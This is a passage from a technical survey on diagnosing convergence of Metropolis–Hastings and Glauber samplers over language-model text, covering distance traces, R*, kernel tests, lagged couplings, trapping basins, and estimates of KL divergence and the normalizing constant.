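Duttweiler and colleagues advise choosing a distance that broadly matches the sampler's moves. For the three-peak problem, they used one that is near 0 when the chain moves easily between two states and 1 when it never moves between them. That distance is useless for long texts. The chance of writing a particular 50-token ending in a single step is tiny, so almost every pair of texts would be nearly 1 apart.

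The share of the text that comes after the first difference is a distance better suited to suffix resampling. If two texts of 500 tokens agree on the first 400, their distance is 0.2, and about 80 percent of cuts let the chain move from one to the other in one step. This distance doesn't count any similarity after the first difference, so two proofs that are identical except that one begins with "First" and the other with "Next" are as far apart as possible.

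Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It ignores meaning, so changing the answer from 12 to 15 may count as one edit while a paraphrase counts as hundreds. It also partly measures length, because it is always at least the difference between the two lengths.

Embedding distance is the distance between the vectors that a neural network produces for two texts. It is usually small for paraphrases, but a changed digit or a missing "not" may also have little effect on it. If the network processes only the first part of a long text, the distance also doesn't reflect the final answer.

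In real data, the choice of distance can determine whether differences between runs are visible. Brusselmans, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the importance of assessing topological convergence in Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, re-examined 1,000 trees that a study of 1,610 Ebola genomes had sampled in three separate runs and combined. Under four of six tree distances, the trace visibly split into the three runs, but under the other two, the runs looked the same and the ESS was good. The differences between runs affected the results, because the runs' summary trees placed several groups of viruses differently.

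In a second study, on HIV, none of the six distances separated the two runs when measured from a single reference tree, but a map of the distances between all pairs of trees did. For text, this suggests using several unrelated distances and more than one reference. Comparing all pairs can be slow. Brusselmans and colleagues needed up to several days for about 500,000 pairs of trees. Computing the edit distance between all pairs of 4,000 texts of 500 tokens takes about 2·10^12 elementary operations with the standard algorithm, while embeddings need only one pass of the network per text and then little computation to compare them.

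When the chains' distance traces agree, the chains look alike as measured by that distance. The evidence is stronger when the traces agree under several distances that ignore different features of the text.

### One effective sample size for the whole text

A distance also makes it possible to calculate an ESS for whole states. Lanfear and colleagues compute the ordinary ESS of the distance from a reference tree, repeat this for many references and take the median. Magee and colleagues add a version that needs no reference. It uses a property of vectors to calculate the autocorrelation at a given lag as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared distance between draws that far apart in the chain to the mean squared distance between unrelated draws. If texts ten steps apart have a mean squared distance of 0.3 and unrelated texts have 0.5, the autocorrelation at lag 10 is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

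Magee and colleagues tested such measures on targets with known probabilities. For each of nine standard data sets, they took up to 4,096 trees from earlier very long runs and treated their estimated probabilities as exact. They ran 100 chains at each of five lengths and measured how much the estimates varied between chains. Then they drew a number of independent trees equal to the ESS and checked whether estimates from these trees varied by the same amount.

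When the ESS was at least 500, the two versions predicted the error in split frequencies about as well as ordinary ESS predicts the error in the mean of a normal variable. Below 500, they were unreliable and sometimes far too high. Many phylogeneticists instead use the ESS of the log-posterior, whose counterpart for a text is log p + r/β. The log-posterior ESS was often much too high in these tests, but on real frog and reptile data it was far lower than the tree ESS. So the ESS of a text's reward or log-probability is no substitute for an ESS of the texts themselves.

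A whole-text ESS can be high even when the text's plan hardly changes. For vectors, the autocorrelation described above is an average over the coordinates, weighted by their variance, so details that change quickly can outweigh the plan. In the earlier idealised model of suffix resampling, suppose that the squared distance is the number of positions at which two texts of 500 tokens differ, and that all tokens vary equally. The τ of the whole text is then the average of the individual tokens' τ values, about 12.6. A run of 10,240 steps has a whole-text ESS of about 810, well above 500, but the ESS of its first token is only about 10.

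### Guessing the chain from the text

If chains have converged and are long enough, a text should contain no clue to which chain produced it. R*, which Lambert and Vehtari (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, tests this with a classifier, a program that learns to assign items to categories. The classifier trains on 70 percent of the draws, labelled by chain, and then guesses the chain for the remaining 30 percent. With N chains,

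R* = N · (share of correct guesses)

With N chains, random guessing is right 1/N of the time and gives an R* of 1, and perfect guessing gives an R* of N. With four chains and 40 percent correct guesses, R* is 1.6.

The classifier can detect differences in how features combine, even when each feature alone looks the same across chains. In one experiment, Lambert and Vehtari drew two variables in four chains, with a correlation of 0.9 in one chain and 0 in the others. Each variable had the same distribution in every chain, so R-hat was below 1.001, but R* averaged 1.14 with one type of classifier and 1.27 with another. Two text chains could similarly have similar rewards and lengths, but the highest rewards could go to long texts in one chain and short texts in the other.

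R* also remains sensitive when there are many chains. When one chain's standard deviation was a third of the others', the median R-hat dropped below 1.01 with 16 or more chains, but R* was still at least 1.10 with 32. Like R-hat, R* needs split chains to detect a trend that all chains share.

The classifiers that Lambert and Vehtari recommend combine many decision trees and work on tables of numbers, so texts must first be converted to embeddings or word counts. A classifier built on a language model can take the texts directly. In both cases, the user can examine which features the classifier used to identify the chain, then check the most important one on new chains. This can reveal a useful summary that nobody had thought to track.

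Correlated draws are a bigger problem for text than for the examples in Lambert and Vehtari's paper. They found that R* exceeds 1 for strongly autocorrelated chains, even stationary ones, and falls as the chains get longer. With text, a random division into training and test sets puts copies of the same text in both. If four converged chains accept half of their proposals and every accepted text is an independent draw, about 65 percent of the test texts have an exact copy in the training set. A classifier that looks up copies and guesses when it finds none is right 74 percent of the time, which gives an R* of 3.0. Removing the copies does not solve the problem, because texts from the same chain still share beginnings that a strong classifier can memorise.

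The remedy is to keep whole chains out of training, but a classifier can't learn to recognise a chain that wasn't in its training data, so the label should be the type of text the chain started from. For example, half the chains might start from base-model draws and half from best-of-100 outputs. The classifier is trained to distinguish the two types on some chains and tested on the others. If each chain supplies only its last text, the test texts are also independent.

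With two equally large groups, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the distance between the groups' distributions. An accuracy of 60 percent on 1,000 independent test texts gives an estimated lower bound on TV of 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.03, so at least one group must be about 0.1 or more from the target. An accuracy of 50 percent shows only that this classifier, with this much training, found no usable difference. The user can measure the classifier's sensitivity by replacing a tenth of one group's texts with texts of a known different kind and seeing whether the accuracy rises.

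A strong classifier may also detect differences that don't matter, such as a preference for semicolons. With 100,000 independent test texts, an accuracy of 51 percent is clearly above chance, but it implies only that the TV is at least about 0.02.

### Kernel tests on embeddings

Kernel tests compare two sets of texts without training a classifier. A kernel measures the similarity of two embeddings. For instance, its value may be 1 for identical vectors and fall towards 0 as they move apart. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity within the first set plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets.

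Suppose two texts have an average similarity of 0.8 if they follow the same plan and 0.3 if they follow different ones. There are two plans, and the first appears in 80 percent of the texts in one set and 50 percent in the other. The average similarities are 0.64 and 0.55 within the sets and 0.55 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.64 + 0.55 − 1.10 = 0.09. If the shares differed by 3 points instead of 30, the squared MMD would be 0.0009. A small basin that is represented in only one set therefore adds very little to it.

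The result also depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it falls very fast, all distinct texts have a similarity near 0 and the test amounts to counting repeats. If it falls very slowly, the test compares little more than the average embeddings. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, an MMD of zero would show that the embeddings have the same distribution in both sets, but the test would still miss any differences that the embedding network discards.

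Users commonly test whether an MMD is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the texts between the two sets many times and recalculating it each time. This assumes the texts are independent, so correlated texts cause false positives. Shuffling whole chains avoids the problem but limits how small the p-value can be. With four chains from each of two kinds of start, there are 35 ways to divide the eight chains into two sets of four, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With two chains of each kind, the smallest is 1/3, which is too large to be significant. Taking only the final text from each of several hundred short chains allows the ordinary shuffle and much smaller p-values.

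A kernel test could compare a chain directly with its target if the user had exact draws from the target. Such draws are available when the reward is constant, as in the earlier tests of sampler code. They are not available with the real reward, so the test has to compare the chain with other chains instead.

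## Can the time to convergence be observed or bounded?

R-hat, distance traces and kernel tests compare texts the chains have already produced. None gives an upper bound on the remaining distance between a chain and its target. Coupling can give one for any number of steps, without needing the normalizing constant Z.

### Two chains that meet

A coupling runs two copies of a chain with shared random numbers. The user may link the copies in any way, as long as each copy on its own still follows the sampler's ordinary rule. Once both copies have the same text, they make identical moves from then on.

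Suppose each copy fills in one word. In the first text, the model gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "white" 0.3. In the second, it gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The two distributions overlap by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the user can make both copies choose the same word 70 percent of the time. They differ the other 30 percent of the time, which is the TV between the two distributions. No other coupling can make them agree more often, so this one is called maximal.

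Now let X be a chain that starts from any text and Y a copy that starts with an exact draw from the target, so that Y follows the target at every step. For any set A of texts, the probability that X is in A minus the probability that Y is in A is at most the probability that X is in A and Y is not. This can happen only if the two texts differ. The largest such gap over all sets is the TV, so

TV from the target after n steps ≤ probability that X and Y have not met by step n

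For suffix resampling, a natural coupling gives both copies the same cut position and the same random number for the acceptance decision. If the two texts agree up to the cut, both copies also receive the same new ending, and they meet if both accept it. In the faster four-text model of the second section, this coupling gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the TV from the worst starting text after 38 steps, which is exactly the mixing time computed from the transition matrix.

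The copies take longer to meet when the texts are longer. If two texts of 500 tokens differ in their first token, the copies can meet only after a cut at the very beginning, which has a probability of 1/500 per step. If both copies accept the resulting complete rewrite one time in ten, 81 percent of pairs have not met after 1,024 steps.

### Lagged chains

The inequality requires an exact draw from the target, which the user doesn't have. One alternative is to bound the meeting time for every possible pair of starting texts. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) quotes such a lemma, published by David Aldous in 1983. Such a lemma is useful for proofs, but nobody can simulate every pair of texts.

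Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, replace the exact draw with a chain that has a head start. Both chains start from the same distribution, such as the base model, but X runs alone for L steps before Y begins. The two then move jointly until they meet, and J is the number of joint steps this takes. For any n,

TV from the target after n steps ≤ average of ⌈(J − n)/L⌉

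where the brackets mean rounding up and negative values count as 0. To derive this, compare the chain's distribution after n steps with its distribution after n+L steps. X and Y supply one text from each, and these texts differ only if J is greater than n, so the TV between the two distributions is at most the probability of that. The TV between n+L and n+2L steps is likewise at most the probability that J exceeds n+L, and so on. The distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows, so the sum of these probabilities bounds the total distance. For a single pair, the number of conditions that hold (J > n, J > n+L, …) is ⌈(J − n)/L⌉.

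Suppose five pairs meet after 20, 60, 90, 150 and 380 joint steps. With a lag of 100, the estimated bound after 100 steps is (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. With a lag of 400 and the same meeting times, it would be (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. A longer lag gives a tighter bound because the sum has fewer terms. When the lag is so long that X has practically converged before Y starts, the formula reduces to the earlier inequality.

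The estimated bound also gives an estimate of the time to convergence. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (2020) applies the method to strings of zeros and ones with a fixed number of ones. It uses 500 pairs of chains with a lag of 1 and reports the first step at which the estimated bound is below 0.01. This time applies to the chosen starting distribution, whereas the mixing time is defined for the worst starting state.

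Biswas and colleagues tested the method on an Ising model like the earlier ring example, but with 1,024 sites instead of five. For a sampler that redraws one site at a time, the bound stayed flat for a long time, even with 500 pairs and a lag of a million steps. The bound fell much faster with parallel tempering, which runs chains at several temperatures and swaps their states. Biswas and colleagues point out that users of such samplers often declare convergence when the plot of a single summary levels off.

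### Estimates that are too low

The average of ⌈(J − n)/L⌉ over all possible runs is an upper bound on the TV, but an estimate of it from a few hundred pairs can fall below the true TV. Biswas and colleagues show this on a target with two equal peaks, where all chains start near one of them. With a lag of 1, all 1,000 pairs met quickly in the nearer peak. When 5,000 pairs were run, some had a chain cross to the other peak first, and those pairs took so long to meet that the estimated bound was very different. With a lag of 18,000, the estimates from 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs agreed.

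The same failure can occur with the slower four-text model, where the base model starts a text with b once in 1,000 times but the target does so almost half the time. With a lag of 1 and 200 pairs, there is a 63 percent chance that every pair starts its joint run among the texts that start with a. In that case, all 200 pairs meet at the first joint step, and the estimated bound is 0 from step 1 onwards, even though the true TV is 0.47.

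Biswas and colleagues suggest raising the lag until the estimated bound at step 0 is close to 1. In this example it is exactly 1 at the shortest lag, so the rule would not lead anyone to raise the lag. Kelly, Ryder and Clarté (2021), in *Lagged couplings diagnose Markov chain Monte Carlo phylogenetic inference*, start the chains far apart and keep raising the lag until the estimates stop changing. This is safer because with a lag of 100, about nine of the 200 pairs start their joint run on different sides, and the estimated bound after one step rises from 0 to about 0.5. But if the base model started a text with b only once in a million times, even a lag of 100 would usually fail to reveal the problem.

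### Slow meeting and slow mixing

Chains may take a long time to meet because of the coupling. Two suffix-resampling chains that use independent random numbers will practically never produce the same 500-token text, however fast they mix. The bound then stays at 1 or above and is uninformative.

Even a sensible coupling can exaggerate the distance. Suppose the reward is constant, so that the base model is the target, and both chains start from base-model draws. The TV is then 0 at every step. But if the two texts have 500 tokens and their first tokens differ, the chains cannot meet until a cut falls at the beginning. The bound takes about 2,300 steps to fall below 0.01 with a very long lag, and about 5,400 with a lag of 1.

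In theory, some coupling always makes the chance that the two chains have not met equal to the TV, but constructing it requires the distributions the user is trying to learn about. Practical couplings are Markovian, meaning that the next pair of states depends only on the current pair, and for some chains every Markovian coupling takes much longer to meet than the chain takes to mix. One such chain samples matchings (sets of edges in a graph that share no endpoints). *Faster Mixing of the Jerrum-Sinclair Chain* (2025) cites a 2001 proof by Kumar and Ramesh that every Markovian coupling needs exponential time on perfect and near-perfect matchings, although another method proves that the chain mixes quickly. The survey *Rapidly Mixing Markov Chains* (2016) reports the same result but adds that when coupling works, it usually gives simpler proofs and much better bounds.

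*On the mixing time of the Diaconis–Gangolli random walk on contingency tables* (Nestoridi and Nguyen, 2018) gives a milder example. The chain changes four entries at a time in an n × n table with fixed row and column sums. It mixes in about n²·log n steps, but under any Markovian coupling, two copies of the chain have at least a 50 percent chance of not having met after n³/100 steps. This is because the last difference between the two tables involves at least four entries, and very few of the possible joint moves remove it without creating another.

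Kelly and colleagues faced a similar obstacle with evolutionary trees. Two chains can make the same proposal only if their trees are already alike in many ways, so the coupling must first make the trees more similar. Their chains did meet, with trees of up to 200 species. Text is easier in one respect, because a cut at the very beginning gives both chains the same candidate whatever their current texts are, but cuts chosen uniformly at random rarely fall there.

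### Changing one token at a time

Sana and colleagues studied the time to convergence for masked language models, using theory, a coupling experiment and long runs. Their chain is Glauber dynamics, the blank-and-refill procedure from the second section. The chain converges even though the models fail the rectangle test, so its mixing time is well defined.

Their main variable is the temperature, which divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even.

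The upper bound on the mixing time depends on how strongly tokens influence one another. The influence of position j on position i is the largest TV distance by which changing the token at j can shift the model's fill-in distribution at i. Let α be the largest total influence that any position receives from all the others. Two coupled chains refill the same position at each step and draw their tokens from a maximal coupling.

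Suppose that each of the n positions currently differs between the two texts with probability at most d. The next step refills a given position with probability 1/n, and the new tokens there differ with probability at most α·d. The limit d therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1−α)/n per step, provided that α is below 1. Since d is at most 1 at the start and there are n positions, the chance that the texts still differ anywhere after t steps is at most n·(1 − (1−α)/n)^t. This gives

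mixing time for a TV of ε ≤ n/(1−α) · (ln n + ln(1/ε))

For 20 tokens, an α of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 300 steps. The published proof sums the influence that one position has on the others, but its definition of α sums the influence that a position receives. The argument above avoids this mismatch and gives the same bound.

The condition that α is below 1 is very hard to meet. On a 14-token sentence, Sana and colleagues estimated α for BERT as at least 1.04 at a temperature of 10 and at least 0.94 at 11. The theorem therefore applies only at temperatures above 10, where the model produces random fragments. The condition may still fail at 11, because the estimates are only lower limits. α is large partly because it is a worst case over all contexts, including coherent sentences in which the model is almost certain of each word. Sana and colleagues conjecture that the chain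 spends most of its time in less coherent text, where tokens influence one another less.

In the coupling experiment, two RoBERTa chains started from independent passages of web text and again refilled the same position with a maximal coupling. The experiment recorded the first step at which the texts agreed, up to a limit of 10,000 steps. Pairs did not meet within 10,000 steps at low temperatures but met quickly at high temperatures. The boundary was at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, far below the 10 that the theorem needs, and it rose for longer texts.

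The published map shows the median meeting time, when only half of the pairs have met. Bounding the TV at 0.01 requires the time by which 99% have met, which is 6.6 times the median if the remaining pairs keep meeting at a constant rate. The chains also had no lag and started from ordinary passages, so their meeting shows that the chain forgets which passage it started from, but not that it has reached its stationary distribution. In the slower four-text model, two chains that start with "a" meet at once, while both are still far from the target. For pairs that did not meet, the experiment alone cannot show whether the cause was slow mixing or a poor coupling.

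### Traps

The direct evidence for slow mixing comes from texts that the chain rarely leaves. Suppose that wherever replacing one token could take the chain out of a basin of texts, the current token is the model's first choice and scores at least Δ higher than any replacement that leads out. At temperature T, each such replacement has probability at most e^(−Δ/T), so with a vocabulary of V tokens, the chain leaves with probability at most V·e^(−Δ/T) per step. If the basin holds no more than half of the stationary probability, the mixing time for a total variation distance of 0.25 is at least e^(Δ/T)/(4V).

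To find such basins, Sana and colleagues ran 30 BERT chains for 10,000 steps each at temperature 1. They flagged a trap when the text's meaning, measured by embeddings, hardly changed over 300 steps. They found 17 traps, which lasted from 150 to 4,950 steps, with a mean of 671. The traps account for about 4 percent of all steps. The longest makes up more than two fifths of that time, and the other 16 lasted about 400 steps on average.

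The longest trap was a string of 15 full stops with a margin of 7.46. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.014 steps on the mixing time, but the chain stayed in the trap for 4,950 steps. The bound is true but useless here, because the margin would have to exceed 11.7 for the bound to reach even one step. The bound is loose mostly because of the factor V, which treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely as the best alternative. The measured probabilities are more informative. The model gave each full stop a probability of at least 0.997, so the chain changes a token at most three times in 1,000 steps on average, and it will often change that token back.

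Only four of the 17 traps meet the theorem's condition. In the other 13, at least one token was not the most probable one under the model, but the rest of the sentence still held the text in place for up to 1,200 steps. One chain spent over 3,000 steps in four traps that were all variants of a sentence about population density. A check for repeated texts would miss part of such a basin.

Sana and colleagues also describe a basin of 100-token texts that contain at least 90 exclamation marks. For 200 random texts with exactly 90, they calculated the expected change in the number of exclamation marks after one step. It was positive for every text at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, and the smallest value at temperature 1 was 0.024. They conclude that the escape time grows exponentially with text length. The evidence is suggestive, but 200 samples don't cover all texts at the edge of the basin, and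 the usual argument for exponential escape times requires the expected change to be positive across a range of counts, not just at 90.

### Distance from the start

Another measure in the same study requires only one chain. Sana and colleagues computed the embedding distance between the current text and the starting text, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and recorded when it first reached 1. At a temperature of 1.4, the median time was proportional to n·log n, where n is the text length, like the theoretical upper bound. At a temperature of 0.1, chains that started from a passage about rabies stayed within an embedding distance of about 0.05 from it for thousands of steps.

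A chain must move away from its starting text to converge. If 60 percent of chains are still within a distance of 0.4 from their starting text, but only 5 percent of texts from the stationary distribution are that close, the TV is at least 0.55. The user rarely knows the percentage for the stationary distribution, but it should be low for a typical starting text and a small distance. A short distance from the start after many steps is therefore good evidence that the chain has not converged.

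A long distance from the start is much weaker evidence, because a chain can move far away and then get stuck. In the study, a chain drifted from a passage about rabies into a string of full stops and was stuck for half the run. Sana and colleagues consider the pattern of distances after 10,000 steps on BERT at a temperature of 1 consistent with fast mixing, but their examples of trapped chains come from the same model, temperature and run length. The first time a chain reaches a given distance also does not show whether it later returns.

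Chains can also lose their starting topic. In 50 BERT chains that started from texts on health, sport, science, food or technology, the average score for the starting topic fell sharply, for example from 0.83 to 0.04 for food. At some point, 46 of these chains passed through text with an above-average politics score, but this doesn't show how much time a converged chain would spend on politics.

The distance from the start can be especially misleading for suffix resampling. In the earlier proof example, the strategy is chosen at token 20 of 1,000, so rewrites after that point can replace 98 percent of the text without changing the strategy.

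### Cutting at decision points

Zhou and colleagues address this weakness by cutting more often where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just risen. Entropy is high when several continuations are plausible. The sampler cuts at each position with a probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise, so a rise of 2 gets 16 times the weight of a rise of 1. Positions where entropy falls get no weight. The acceptance rule corrects for the uneven cuts, as described in the first section.

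Their theorem compares this rule with uniform cuts in a model they call a reasoning tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete text of N tokens. At most positions only one next token is possible, but every path has k branch points, where the text can continue in at least two ways. The first branch point is at token b. The theorem bounds the mixing time from above for entropy-guided cuts and from below for uniform cuts:

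- entropy-guided cuts: at most e^(2η)·k·ln(1/ε) steps
- uniform cuts: at least a constant times N/b steps, where the constant depends on ε

The number η measures how uneven the tree is, and is 0 when all complete texts have equal probability under both the target and the proposal.

The first bound follows from a coupling argument. An entropy-guided cut falls on the first branch point with probability 1/k, and the sampler then rewrites every choice in the text. With probability at least e^(−2η), the result of that step is equivalent to a fresh draw from the target, independent of the current text. Two coupled chains can share this draw, so they meet with probability at least e^(−2η)/k per step. The second bound follows from the argument in the proof example, where a chain keeps its first choice until a cut falls early enough.

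For a 1,000-token text with ten branch points, the first at token 20, entropy-guided cuts need at most 46 steps to reach a TV of 0.01 when η is 0. If the first branch point offers two strategies, this is the earlier proof example, where uniform cuts need at least 194 steps. But when η is 1, the upper bound for entropy-guided cuts rises to 340 steps, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they are faster.

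Real texts are far less even. If the log-probabilities of two solutions differ by 10, the power distribution with an exponent of 4 makes one of them e^40 times as probable as the other. η must then be at least 20, which puts the upper bound above 10^17 steps. Zhou and colleagues describe the even tree as the hardest case, and it is hard for uniform cuts. But because its η is 0, one complete rewrite from the first branch point is already an exact draw from the target. A sampler that always cut there would need k times fewer steps than the theorem allows for entropy-guided cuts. The theorem therefore shows how much cutting too late slows sampling, but not why a sampler should ever revise later decisions.

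The theorem also assumes that entropy rises by the same amount at every branch point and never elsewhere, and that the chain works on the complete text from the start. The experiments instead follow Karan and Du's schedule, with ten proposals per stage. In the example with an η of 0, ten steps guarantee only a TV of at most 0.35. The convergence argument also requires a cut that rewrites the whole text, but the pseudocode, taken literally, never rewrites the first token, because the rise in entropy is defined only from the second token onwards.

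Zhou and colleagues tested whether a rise in entropy marks a decision. They cut solutions to competition mathematics problems at positions with large rises and at positions with very small ones, then rewrote the ending 16 times from each cut. The share of distinct final answers among the rewrites was 63 percent for large rises and 47 percent for small ones. This modest difference supports the idea, but the experiment did not match the cuts by position. If large rises tend to come earlier in a solution, that alone could produce more varied answers.

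They also used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge whether the text at a cut offered a genuine choice, without indicating which method had made the cut. It classified 19.6 percent of entropy-guided cuts and 5.6 percent of uniform ones as genuine choices on the mathematics problems, and 29.0 and 9.3 percent on programming problems. If the labels are right, entropy-guided cuts fall on genuine choices about three times as often as uniform ones, but most still do not, whereas in the theorem all of them fall on branch points.

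Zhou and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two cutting rules, but not their mixing times, in six combinations of model and benchmark, with significance tests that allow for repeated runs on the same question. Entropy-guided cuts were significantly more accurate in two combinations. Accuracy rose from 72.1 to 78.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, and from 75.8 to 79.3 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base on the programming benchmark HumanEval. Three of the other differences were small or uncertain gains, and one was a small loss. Faster mixing could explain the gains, but so could a chain that finds a probable solution sooner and then never leaves it. Measuring the meeting times of coupled chains under both rules would help to distinguish these explanations.

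## Can the distance to the target be estimated on a full-size model?

A coupling bounds the distance through meeting times, so the bound is loose whenever the copies meet late. The alternative is to estimate the distance itself. With q for the distribution of the chain's text after a given number of steps, the identity from the first section is

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p) − (average of r under q)/β + log Z

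The chain's texts give the average reward directly, but not Z or the probabilities q(y) that KL(q‖p) requires.

If q were another language model, such as a fine-tuned version of the base model, only Z would be missing. The user could draw texts from q and average log q(y) − log p(y). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is unbiased but noisy, and that it can be negative although the divergence never is. Suppose q gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and p gives each 0.5. The log-ratio for a sampled token is 0.18 or −0.22, so an estimate from one draw is negative 40 percent of the time, while the true average is 0.02. Their estimator computes the exact average over possible next tokens at every position instead of using the sampled log-ratio, and its variance is never larger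 than that of the simple estimate. A Metropolis–Hastings chain does not provide next-token probabilities for q, so the user must either estimate q from the texts alone or find a check that does not need it.

### Divergence from sample frequencies

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) estimates q from the texts. The target is the base model restricted to texts that follow a grammar, such as the syntax of a database test file. This means a reward of 0 for valid texts and minus infinity for the rest, so Z is the probability that the base model writes a valid text. The usual approach, grammar-constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the grammar, but it distorts the distribution because it ignores how likely each beginning is to end in a valid text. The paper's method starts from a text produced this way, uses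 the same decoder to propose new endings, and corrects the distortion with an acceptance step.

To measure progress, they collect a batch of samples and let q̂(y) be the share of the batch that equals y. They then compute KL(q̂‖p). On valid texts p equals Z·π, so

KL(q̂‖p) = KL(q̂‖π) − log Z

The offset −log Z is the same for every sampler on a given task. On the database task, 2 of 500 base-model texts were valid, so the offset is about 5.5. With only two successes, it could plausibly be from 4.2 to 7.6.

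The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36 tasks, of which 15 involved string and integer expressions, 15 bit-vector arithmetic and 6 sentence parsing. It compared uniformly chosen cuts, cuts weighted towards positions where the model is uncertain, and cuts always at the beginning, which rewrite the whole text. For each chain length from 1 to 10 steps, it took one text from each of 100 runs. After ten steps, the measure was lower than for grammar-constrained decoding by a factor of 2.1 with uniform cuts, 2.4 with weighted cuts and 5.1 with complete rewrites (geometric means). Compared with ASAp, an earlier method that learns from past invalid texts, the factors were 4.0, 5.1 and 8.7. The accompanying plot covers only the bit-vector tasks, so these factors may not describe all 36.

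The factor by which the measure falls is hard to interpret when both values contain the same unknown offset. If the measure falls from 12 to 6 and the offset is 5.5, KL(q̂‖π) falls from 6.5 to 0.5, so the divergence shrinks by a factor of 13 while the measure shrinks by a factor of 2.

A more serious problem is that q̂ is a poor substitute for q when texts rarely repeat. If all 100 samples are distinct, each has q̂(y) = 1/100, and the measure reduces to

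(average of −log p(y) over the samples) − log 100

This value is the average surprisal of the texts minus a constant of 4.6. Any sampler that produces more likely texts gets a lower value, whether or not the target also gives those texts more probability.

Suppose the offset is zero and the target spreads half its probability evenly over a million short texts and the other half evenly over 10^12 long ones. The surprisal is 14.5 for a short text and 28.3 for a long one. One hundred exact draws from the target score about 21.4 − 4.6 = 16.8. A sampler that never produces a long text gets a much better score, 14.5 − 4.6 = 9.9, although its TV from the target is 0.5. A sampler that returns the same short text 100 times scores 14.5, which is also better than the score of the exact draws.

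The measure works better when a few texts hold most of the probability. With exact draws from ten equally likely texts, its average excess over the offset is only about 0.05. Some short expressions may come close to this case, but a database test file of up to 1,024 tokens does not. On that task, the three samplers ranked in the opposite order on this measure and on usefulness, which Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues judged by how much of the database code the generated files exercised. They suggest that weighted cuts explore more variants of a text. The differences were small, and they could also arise because the measure gives better scores to likely texts.

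The published generation settings may also have affected the measure, because they truncate the next-token probabilities at 90 percent, which lowers the average surprisal.

Computing the same statistic for 100 exact draws would solve this problem. A sampler whose statistic is below the value for the exact draws would then be as suspect as one whose statistic is above it. On the database task, 0.4 percent of base-model texts are valid, so 100 exact draws take about 25,000 generations. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues left out this comparison as impractical.

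### Exact draws by rejection

The same approach works for a reward with a known maximum r_max. The user draws a text from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). The texts kept are independent, exact draws from the target. On average,

generations per exact draw = exp(r_max/β)/Z

In the three-text example at β = 1, the average number of draws per kept text is 7.39/2.15, or about 3.4. The user needs to know r_max but not Z, because this average can be estimated from the share of texts kept as the draws accumulate.

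Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) obtained exact draws this way in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their targets multiplied the base probability by a classifier's probability that a text is toxic, or that it is a one-star review, and such a weight can't exceed 1. When they instead required the classifier to be more than 99 percent sure that a story was toxic, one exact draw could take hundreds of thousands of generations.

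Exact draws from the target make the earlier comparisons of whole texts more informative. If a classifier can distinguish the chains' texts from exact draws with 60 percent accuracy, the TV distance between the chains and the target is at least about 0.2. This is twice the bound obtained earlier by comparing two groups of chains. Exact draws improve a kernel test in the same way.

The share a of base-model texts that the user keeps also gives a guaranteed upper bound on the TV for suffix resampling. If no text is longer than N tokens, every step has a probability of at least a/N of being equivalent to a fresh draw from the target, whatever the current text is, so the TV after n steps is at most (1 − a/N)^n. With a = 1/90 and N = 500, the bound falls below 0.01 after about 207,000 steps. An exact draw in the same setting takes 90 generations, so exact sampling is better wherever this bound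 can be applied.

If the maximum reward is unknown, the user can choose a cap and keep every text whose reward exceeds it. The result is an exact sample from the target with the reward capped at that value. A higher cap gives a better approximation to the original target but makes the sampler slower. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) calls its version of this method quasi rejection sampling and provides explicit convergence bounds and diagnostics. The paper tests the method on paraphrases and on text with prescribed statistical properties.

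For the power distribution, the reward is a multiple of log p(y), which can't exceed zero, so zero is a safe maximum. With α = 4, however, the share of texts kept is the sum of p(y)^4 over all texts, which is at most 10^−60 if the most likely text has a probability of 10^−20.

### Two estimates of Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model. The average of exp(−r/β) under the target is 1/Z, because the weights cancel:

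sum over texts of [p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z]·exp(−r(y)/β) = 1/Z

A user can therefore estimate Z from base-model draws and 1/Z from the chain, then check whether they agree. In the three-text example at β = 1, exact draws from the target would give 1/Z = 0.464, which matches Z = 2.15. A chain still at the base model's distribution would give 0.724, which implies Z = 1.38.

When the reweighting is strong, Z depends mostly on high-reward texts that the base model seldom writes, and 1/Z depends mostly on low-reward texts that samples from the target seldom include. The table below assumes that rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum five standard deviations above the mean. Its last two columns show how many independent draws each average needs for a standard error of 10 percent.

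| β | Generations per exact draw | Base-model draws for Z | Target draws for 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 170 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 5,400 |
| 0.25 | 190,000 | 1.7 million | 750 million |

At β = 0.25, with 1,000 draws from the base model and 1,000 from the target, the two estimates of log Z would typically be about 6.4 and 9.3 respectively, while the true value is 7.8. A gap of about three between the estimates therefore doesn't show that the chain is wrong.

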